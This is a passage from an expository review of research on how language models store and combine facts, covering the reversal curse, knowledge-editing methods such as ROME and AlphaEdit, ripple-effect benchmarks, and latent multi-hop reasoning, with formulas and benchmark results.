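Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a transformer can learn to reverse facts if it does not have to deal with names. They represented each invented entity with a single vector, instead of a name made of tokens, and trained ordinary transformers to predict the second entity in a fact from the first. The training data contained every fact about one group of entities in both orders, but each fact about another group in only one order. With 50,000 entities in the first group, the models scored about 0.95 on the missing reverse facts about the second. The score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

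When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, such as a first name and surname, accuracy on the reverse facts fell to zero. They connect this with the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain or network combines scattered information into one thing. They argue that the model fails to bind its representation of Tom Cruise when it reads about him to its representation of him as a possible answer, because the first emerges in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Grosse and colleagues had suggested much the same division.

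They also think similar names interfere with each other. A model builds its representation of a person from the tokens of the name, so a training step about one Smith also shifts its representation of other Smiths. To test both ideas, they changed the model so that it predicted its internal representation of the answer instead of the tokens of the name. It could then reverse many facts, but it did worse when more entities shared each name and when it had more layers. Adding a memory layer that kept the entities apart improved the results considerably. To make these changes, the researchers had to know where the model represented each entity and that every name belonged to exactly one entity, which is not true of ordinary text.

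A small change to the toy model shows how a fact could become reversible. In the original version, the training step wrote the fact into *W* and left the vectors alone. Suppose instead that each relation has its own matrix, shared by all the people it applies to, and that learning a fact changes the people's vectors. If *M* is the matrix for "husband", the score for "*a*'s husband is *b*" is *a*ᵀ*Mb*. Let the matrix for "wife" be *M*ᵀ, which is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. The score for "*b*'s wife is *a*" is then *b*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*a*, which always equals *a*ᵀ*Mb*, so any change to the two vectors that teaches the model one fact also teaches it the other.

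Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found that some transformers learn a structure like this. They trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training text included every relation for half of the families, but left out who was whose father or mother for the other half. A model could work out the missing facts by reversing the ones about sons and daughters.

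Whether the models got the missing facts right depended on weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages memorization. With little weight decay, all the models learned the training text perfectly but did poorly on the missing facts. When weight decay was increased, some models reached almost perfect accuracy on those facts while others still failed, although the models differed only in their random starting point.

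Kim and colleagues then examined the internals of one model of each type. In the middle layers of the successful model, they could fit a matrix for each relation that identified the right relative more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing within the family. Reversing the "husband" matrix produced a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" produced one for "father". The unsuccessful model had no such structure.

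This difference also determined whether editing a fact reliably changed the answers to related questions. They changed a woman's husband from one man to another and checked whether the model now gave her as the new man's wife and him as her children's father. The direct edit succeeded in both types of model, but only the models that could reverse facts reliably updated the related answers. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in how well edits spread (*R*² = 0.939). So a transformer can store a fact in a form that both directions use. However, Kim and colleagues tested small models trained only on eight family relations in a fixed format, and they leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text have anything similar.

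### Small changes to the training text

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so a remedy that works in fine-tuning would be more useful. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add sentences to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They prove that such sentences are enough to make a simplified one-layer transformer reverse facts it has seen in only one order.

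A two-by-two table can show the idea behind the proof. The rows stand for Alice and Bob as input, and the columns for Alice and Bob as output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column to 1. Many tables would fit this one fact, but in this setting training tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows follow a common pattern. That table has zeros everywhere else, including in Bob's row and Alice's column.

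The added sentences also set the entries for Alice followed by Alice and Bob followed by Bob to 1, leaving only the entry for Bob followed by Alice undetermined. The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, if that entry is 0, and 2 if it is 1, which makes the two rows identical. The simplest table, the one with the lower norm, therefore links Bob to Alice, although no training sentence went in that direction. The full proof also includes vectors for the relations, which determine whether the model should answer with the wife or repeat the name.

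In a real language model the remedy works only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on reverse questions rose from about zero to about 50 percent. Plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model learned from them to copy the name in the question, and about 60 percent of the time it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Ma and colleagues had to use sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, and they got the best results by repeating each original fact six times.

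Accuracy also fell sharply with longer names, from close to 100 percent for "names" that were single-token numbers to 10 percent for names of three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that models have less trouble reversing facts about entities than facts about names. The drop also makes the remedy hard to apply to real people, whose full names usually take several tokens.

### Training in both directions

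The most direct remedy is reverse training, which adds text with the order of its parts reversed. *Physics of Language Models* recommends rewriting important documents this way before training. This works because the model is then trained on the fact in the order in which it will have to produce it. But somebody has to produce the additional text, and the model still doesn't infer the reversed fact from the original by itself.

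Another approach keeps the facts the same but changes what the model has to predict. In masked language modeling, the model predicts words blanked out of a sentence, using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this with BERT-Large, an older model built for masked language modeling. They also tested a variant for ordinary language models, in which the model is given a sentence with blanks and trained to produce the complete sentence. If the blank replaces Daphne Barrington's name, the model has already been given the text about her film when it has to predict her name.

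Both methods helped. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4 percent of the reverse questions correctly, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45 percent with the variant. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the figures were 60.2 and 16.7 percent. But when the researchers never blanked out the item that the reverse question asked for, such as the name "Daphne Barrington", the models never had to predict it from the surrounding words, and accuracy fell to zero in every test.

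Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether these models had learned one fact that they could use in both directions, or two separate facts. They compared the internal states in the feed-forward layers just before the model answered the forward and reverse questions. If both answers drew on a single stored fact, one might expect these states to be more alike than the states for unrelated facts. In both types of model, they were far apart.

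The two states could still have had a regular relationship, such as a fixed shift that turned any fact into its reverse. To check, the researchers subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear probe to tell whether a difference came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. The probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts in Gemma-3, and mostly could not distinguish them from two facts about the same person in BERT-Large. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

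This evidence is only suggestive. Just before answering, one state has to lead to a film and the other to a person's name, so they might differ a lot even if an earlier layer had used a shared record. The comparison of distances covered only 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated relationship. Kim and colleagues' method would test this more directly, by changing the fact in one direction and checking whether the answer in the other direction changes too. If the entries are separate, a model that answers correctly in both directions could contradict itself after someone updates only one entry.

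## Edited facts whose consequences stay the same

When a fact changes, other facts besides its reverse should change too. If a footballer signs for a club in another country, he also has a new league, a new manager and a new home stadium. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. Knowledge editing is a convenient way to test for them because it changes a single fact in a model's weights, and researchers can then check what else has changed.

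### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later methods build on. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the object, for example with Paris.

To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores such facts, they ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but copied in one internal state from the first run, a form of activation patching. If this made "Seattle" more likely again, that state carried information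 the model needed.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, so ROME edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer.

Inside the feed-forward part, a matrix *W* turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory. The input is a key *k*, which stands for the subject, and the output *Wk* is a value, which stands for what the model knows about that subject. The edit then takes three steps:

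1. Find the key. The researchers put the subject's name after 50 short random texts and average the inputs that reach *W* at the name's last token. Call this average *k*ₑ.
2. Find a new value. They search for an output *v*ₑ that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt but hardly changes what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The weights stay the same during this search.
3. Change *W* so that it returns *v*ₑ for *k*ₑ and disturbs other pairs as little as possible.

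The third step has an exact solution:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

Here *C* summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. For any other key *k*, the new matrix returns

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + *s*(*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ), with *s* = *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* / *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ

The number *s* measures how much the two keys overlap, and it is 1 for the edited key. If *s* is 0.1 for some other fact, that fact's value moves a tenth as far in the same direction, even if the fact is unrelated to the Space Needle. If *s* is 0, the value doesn't change, even if the edit implies that it should. A question about the Space Needle's country uses nearly the same key as a question about its city, so *W* returns nearly the same new value for both. But the search chose that value to produce "Paris", and it might not also produce "France".

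In a test with 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the question was reworded. Some edits also affected more than the edited sentence. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible facts like these without evidence. They also note that each edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits.

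### How AlphaEdit protects other facts

Each ROME edit slightly disturbs other facts whose keys overlap with the edited one, and the damage builds up over many edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, reduce it by removing the part of each change that would affect a protected set of facts. They take 100,000 facts at random from Wikipedia and collect their keys in a matrix *K*. If Δ is the change an edit would make to *W*, they multiply it by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that

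(*W* + Δ*P*)*K* = *WK*

The layer then returns the same values as before for all the protected keys. For example, if each key had only three numbers and all the protected keys lay in one plane, the projection would keep only the part of the edit that acts at right angles to that plane. Real keys leave hardly any direction completely free, so AlphaEdit also uses directions in which the protected keys vary very little.

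Fang and colleagues compared editing methods by making 2,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 out of 100 for producing the new facts and 67.9 for leaving facts about similar subjects alone. ROME, which Meng and colleagues had intended for one edit at a time, scored 64.4 and 49.4. The unedited model scored 89.5 on similar subjects, so AlphaEdit still noticeably damaged the model's knowledge of them.

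The projection also doesn't account for logical relations between facts. If the random sample includes a fact that should change with the edit, the method preserves that fact's old value too.

### One edit and its neighborhood

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test what happens around an edited fact. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They check its effects by six criteria:

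- Logical generalization: Prince is now also Nicholas's sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's profession.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas, because Prince founded it.
- Subject aliasing: Nicholas is also the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
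- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues report 5,000 edits in their abstract, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. They scored each editing method only on edits that had worked, and only on questions whose original answers the model had known, so a missing background fact should not explain a failure.

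They tested ROME and two other methods that change the weights. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to make an ordinary training step more local. As a baseline, they left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three subsets. The results for the editing methods are from GPT-2 XL, and those for the baseline are from the much larger GPT-3.

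| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 44.4 |
| Compositionality I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 89.8 |
| Compositionality II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 82.2 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 |

Scores for subject aliasing were much higher, at least 86.8 percent in every setting. Comparison with the baseline is fairer within a single model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. On randomly chosen subjects, this model averaged 48.7 percent over the six criteria after ROME edits and 82.5 percent with the new fact in the prompt. It could therefore draw many of these conclusions from the prompt, but did so less reliably from what ROME had written into its weights.

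LLaMA gave the original answer to only about a fifth of 200 questions that it got wrong after ROME edits. In 45 percent of cases it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. So the edit usually disrupted the old answer to the related question without producing the correct new one.

Logical generalization was harder for edits to facts about popular subjects. On GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, ROME scored 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a fact about a popular subject.

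### Chains of edited facts

*MQuAKE* tests only questions that chain together two to four facts. One question is which city houses the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The original chain goes from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, his employer, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing. A model that still retrieves Stanton as the creator will answer Emeryville.

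Before any editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of these questions, although it could recall every fact in the chains. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3 percent of the edited facts but answered only 7.4 percent of the questions. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2 percent of the facts and answered 7.0 percent of the questions. The scoring was lenient, since the model needed to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. Having the model write out its reasoning raised the score after ROME edits to 19.9 percent, about half the unedited model's score with written reasoning.

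The result was even worse for real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. ROME successfully inserted all these facts, but accuracy on the questions that depended on them fell from 34.3 percent to 0.3 percent.

Methods that keep the new facts outside the weights do better here too. *MQuAKE* proposes one that stores the edits in a list, has the model break the question into steps, and checks each intermediate answer against the list. With this method, GPT-J got 38.9 percent right. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reached 81.7 percent with the same model by putting the new fact and five worked examples in the prompt. The examples came from *MQuAKE* itself, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its questions.

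### Results from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-J, which dates from 2021, and with newer editing methods. In Shi's 2026 experiments, newer models fine-tuned on a fact still got most of its consequences wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of failure for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed, but they also made the model lose 64.7 percent of the nearby facts that should have stayed. AlphaEdit updated more related facts than ROME (66.8 percent against 60.5) but also lost more nearby ones (71.2 percent against 65.9), so protecting a random sample of Wikipedia, as AlphaEdit does, evidently does not protect the facts closest to the edit.

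Huang and colleagues argue that an editor has to plan all these changes together. Suppose that two related facts have keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ and should get the values *v*₁ and *v*₂. The edited matrix *W*′ then has to satisfy

*W*′(*k*₁ − *k*₂) = *v*₁ − *v*₂

If the keys are close together and the values far apart, the matrix has to greatly magnify a small difference, which is likely to disturb other facts. Their method, joint neighborhood optimization, starts from a list of facts that should change and facts that should stay. It chooses the new values for the whole list at once, favoring similar values for facts with similar keys and smaller changes where a key is close to that of a fact to be kept. If the chosen values would not produce the new answers, it makes no edit. Otherwise it makes the change much as AlphaEdit would.

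On RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, this raised Llama 3 8B's score for logical generalization to 72.1 percent, compared with 63.1 for the best of nine earlier methods. Relation specificity rose from 58.7 to 72.4 percent. But recall of the edited facts was slightly worse, at 96.2 percent instead of 99.2, partly because the method rejected some of the edits.

Logical rules applied outside the model produce a list of an edit's consequences, and the method then edits those facts explicitly, so these gains do not mean that a single edit now spreads by itself. The earlier methods in the comparison also received the list. Even with this help, the model failed more than a quarter of the tests of logical generalization.

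### Why ripples are messy

The formula for ROME suggests that an edit spreads to facts whose keys overlap with the edited one, and Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found a similar pattern across all of a model's weights. For any fact, one can calculate which small change in the weights would raise the probability of its answer fastest. This is the fact's gradient, and Qin and colleagues compare the gradients of two facts *x* and *y* by the cosine of the angle between them:

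GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*x*), ∇*P*(*y*))

If a training step changes the weights by η∇*P*(*x*), where η is small, the probability of *y* changes by about η∇*P*(*x*)·∇*P*(*y*). So learning *x* also makes *y* more likely if the two gradients point the same way. If they are at right angles, learning *x* barely changes the probability of *y*, which is why the toy model of the reversal curse failed.

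Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared this similarity with how well each edit spread. The correlation reached 0.85, though they acknowledge that this does not prove causation. Their results also fall into two clusters, probably because some edits worked and others did not, and the gap between the clusters may account for part of the correlation.

Still, gradient similarity helps explain some odd mistakes. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so an edit that strengthened one strengthened the other. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again, and the gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the one for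 "Arabic". Shi's example of the skater whose official language became "Latvia" is similar. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in English or Chinese and asked about the fact in the other language, gradient similarity was near zero and the edit rarely carried over.

Facts can also be close together inside the model without any logical connection. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses "ripple effect" for the damage an edit does to such facts. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that even the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.5 percent of unrelated facts. Huang and colleagues found that damage increased steadily as the keys of facts that should stay the same got closer to the key of the edited fact. Edits spread most usefully when the keys were moderately close, and could spread less usefully when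 they were closer still.

### A crude tool or a divided mind

When an edit fails to change a model's related answers, this counts against the integrated-agent argument only if the model has the new fact and cannot use it. By the usual standard it has the fact, since it answers a direct question correctly. But ROME only makes one answer likely for one subject, which is much less than happens when a person learns something. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the form of ROME's change can reveal which layer it altered. If a surgeon could alter a single memory in someone's brain, that person might contradict herself too, and nobody would conclude much from this about how her mind normally works.

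In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) add that models may never have learned to revise their beliefs. The pretraining text stays the same throughout training, so a model never has to replace an old fact with a new one and work out what follows. They see little reason why training a model for a few steps to give "Cowboy Carter" as Beyoncé's latest album should make it rationally update its other beliefs about her.

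The editing tool cannot be the whole explanation, though, because how a model stores its facts also matters. Kim and colleagues edited two types of small model in the same way, and the edits carried over to the reverse facts only in the models that stored relations in a reversible form. Shi did not target a particular layer in the basic procedure and still found stale consequences.

Hase and colleagues list three possible reasons why a model's answers about a fact's consequences may stay the same after the fact is edited: the editing method is at fault, the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or the model imitates many authors and has no single set of beliefs. Only the second would clearly show that the model's own beliefs conflict. If the third is right, an edit might change what one imitated author believes and leave the others' beliefs alone. The cause can't be identified from the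 failure alone.

### Edits with no single right set of consequences

Some ripple effects of an edit cannot be judged successes or failures, because nobody can say what should have changed. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, Canadian, or from a third country. An editor can insert the statement, but there is no agreed probability that the model should then assign to Obama being American. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

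The consequences of a new fact also depend on one's other beliefs and on the fact's source. The WALL-E question assumes that the film's new creator is the James Watt who worked at the University of Glasgow. He was an eighteenth-century engineer, so a sensible person who read that James Watt created WALL-E would probably think of another man with the same name. A model that did not answer "Beijing" would be marked wrong, although its answer might be more reasonable.

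This objection is weaker against other tests. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, there is little doubt about who is married to the prime minister, yet ROME-edited models almost always failed such questions. The objection also doesn't account for a model answering "Syria" when asked for a language.

Hase and colleagues also built a small world in which the right consequences are known even when they are only probable. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on sentences about people and things from Wikidata. In this world a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and a separate statistical model calculates what a rational reader of the same sentences should believe:

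*P*(job) = Σ *P*(job | school) × *P*(school)

The sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. As an invented example, suppose an edit makes it 95 percent likely that a woman attended a certain university and leaves a 5 percent chance that she attended her original school. If 40 percent of the university's graduates and 10 percent of the original school's are politicians, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 38.5 percent.

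Hase and colleagues edited their language model by fine-tuning it on one new fact at a time. The model learned the new facts, but when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave the right new answer only 1 percent of the time. For example, after learning that Grace Stone Coates had studied at a different university, it still gave her most likely occupation as Hollywood producer, when the edit should have changed it to politician. The researchers caution that their model was small and had not learned what "not" and "or" mean, so a larger one might do better on the same test.

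## Two known facts that the model does not combine

An edit replaces a fact the model already knew, so the old fact may interfere with the new one. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing."

### Two invented facts

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training text also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so the models had plenty of examples of combining facts. For the other 243 pairs, the text contained only the two separate facts.

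The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they did well on the 243 unseen two-hop questions when they could first write out the linking fact, such as that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. To check for partial progress, Balesni and colleagues also tracked the probability that the two open models assigned to the correct city. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability of a city chosen at random from the other answers.

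The order of the layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model has to find Russ's spouse in a lower layer than the one that holds her birthplace, but if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues tested the effect of layer order directly on Llama 3 8B by training the facts about spouses into roughly the first 12 layers and the facts about birthplaces into the next 12. Accuracy still didn't rise above chance.

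They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for representing Hay at layer 10, right after the words that describe her. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

The model did answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document. It may not have combined the facts to do so, because a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing can teach a model to connect Russ with Showing directly.

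### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues first published these results in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and wrote in the abstract that models "completely fail" at the task. They gave the revised version a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, because a further experiment had a different result.

In this experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. It had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. A two-hop question, such as who created Nadia's favorite language, required both facts. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, the model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly.

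If the two kinds of error were independent, the model should have answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65), so it combined the facts in less than a third of the cases where it knew both. Some of its correct answers were also lucky guesses. When Shi reran the experiment, the model got 8 percent of the questions right before it had learned any of the invented facts, and 17 percent afterward. Still, no document in the pretraining text connects Nadia with Odersky, so any improvement over guessing is good evidence of latent reasoning.

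The revised paper concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and that artificial training can hide this ability, while memorized answers can make it look stronger than it is. This matters for safety because a model that could not combine even two facts without writing them down would have to write out any complicated plan, where people could read it. The first version seemed to support the hope that models are limited in this way, but the revised version gives much less reason for it.

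Balesni and colleagues found it surprising that one real fact made such a difference, and they left the explanation to later work.

### Real facts in newer models

Combining two real facts makes a more realistic test if the resulting question is too odd for any document to have answered. Yang and colleagues had found that models asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" often identify the singer internally, but they found weaker evidence that models then use his identity to find his mother. A set of questions from January 2026 links facts through numbers, for instance by asking which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning.

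| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models performed at or near chance on four-hop questions. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. The tester supplied the beginning of the answer to make the model respond immediately, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the service did not return. The unusual setup could also have made its answers worse.

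The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens placed between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 percent of the two-hop questions correctly and Opus 4 answered 17 percent.

Counting to 300 helps a model remember who won a prize. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied this effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding a row of dots after questions such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?" raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent. The models used the dots as extra places to work on the question. Attention carried information from the question to the dots and then to the answer, and intermediate results appeared in the internal states at the dots. On other tasks, copying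 these states from one question to another often changed the answer. Like any longer prompt, the filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so it probably helps more with looking up facts than with longer chains of steps.

Brauer and colleagues also asked for sums of two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, they could usually find both numbers in its internal states, but not their total. In these cases, the model had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

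OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to manage longer chains. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, each one at least 20 times, telling them not to reason. In one series, the model had to identify the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time when the question named the capital, 70 percent of the time when it named only the river the capital is on, 62 percent when it named another city on the river, and 20 percent when it described that city as Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored 30, 0, 4 and 0 percent on the same four questions.

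Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. These are rough figures from a small set of handwritten questions, and they can't be compared directly with the table. But the questions were new, so Astra had probably not memorized the answers. Its accuracy also fell as the chain got longer, as one would expect if it was working through the steps.

Smaller models can barely do this. The models in *Physics of Language Models* all scored at least 99.1 percent on a one-hop question about a birth year. On a two-hop version, only models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and most of the others were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage. The open models in the experiments on invented facts are about this size, so their failures may be weak evidence of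 what Astra would do.

### Facts learned only as answers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the difference that one real fact makes. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world in which 20 relations link each entity to others. The training data included every fact in this world, along with two-hop questions that used only some of those facts.

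After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared in practice questions, even if the model had only seen the first fact by itself. But if the second fact had never appeared in a practice question, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the model answers a single question, such as where Hay was born, its lower layers find the answer, "Showing", and its upper layers only have to turn that representation into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify Hay, so the upper layers have to find his birthplace, which learning the single fact never trained them to do.

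To test this, they measured how well a fixed linear formula could predict the model's final state from its state at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single questions, which suggests that the upper layers were only translating a finished answer into output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity.

This account fits both of Balesni and colleagues' results. Their models had learned Hay's birthplace only as a single fact, and failed to use it as the second hop. The models had learned who created Scala in pretraining, where many documents probably use that fact while referring to the language only indirectly. That would make it more like a practiced fact. The explanation remains a conjecture for large models, since the experiment behind it used a tiny transformer and no real language.

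Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies based on this account. They first trained the upper layers further on the same single facts, starting from internal states instead of words, and the model answered the difficult questions much better. They also tried a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The weights that find Hay's birthplace when she is named can then also find it when the model has had to work out who she is. This model learned to answer all four kinds of two-hop question.

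Subramani suspects that looping also explains Astra's long chains. The result from the small transformer makes this more plausible, but it isn't strong evidence about Astra, whose design is still known partly from rumor.

Another remedy is similar to the sentences, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", that helped models reverse facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), by Lin, Chen and Xu, adds training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. In artificial settings, this is enough for a transformer to combine two facts that it learned separately. Without these examples, the model can learn "Russ leads to Hay" and "Hay leads to Showing" with unrelated internal representations of Hay, which leaves the two facts unconnected.

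### Moving a fact to another layer

A fact that a large model fails to use in a two-hop question may be present in another layer. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested six open models with facts from biomedical and academic databases. They call the difference between recalling a new fact and reasoning with it the knowing–using gap.

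In one example, a model learns that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to name the drug that targets the protein expressed in the embryo. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97 to nearly 100 percent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the questions that required combining two of them.

The models did much better on questions that asked for the one thing two facts have in common, such as the protein that carries two given drugs, with accuracy between 77 and 98 percent. The answer to these questions is the word that fine-tuning has taught the model to produce, whereas in the chained questions that word is only an intermediate step.

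Dai and colleagues then used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching. They ran the chained question, copied the internal state at the word "embryo" from one layer, and inserted that state into another layer while the model processed the same question again. They tried every pair of layers, which makes 784 (28 × 28) combinations in a model with 28 layers. The patch adds no new information, so if it produces the right answer, the model must already have had something it needed, but in the wrong layer.

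With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its original level. For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical facts, it went from 12 to 50 percent, compared with 39 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning. Patching in a state from an unrelated fact raised accuracy only to 19 percent, so disturbing the model at random explains only a small part of the gain. The researchers chose the best layers by checking which ones led to the right answer, so self-patching cannot be used in practice. Even with layers chosen this way, about half the answers were wrong.

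Patching helped most when it copied a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers the model can recall them from, but often doesn't make them available to the middle layers that do multi-hop reasoning.

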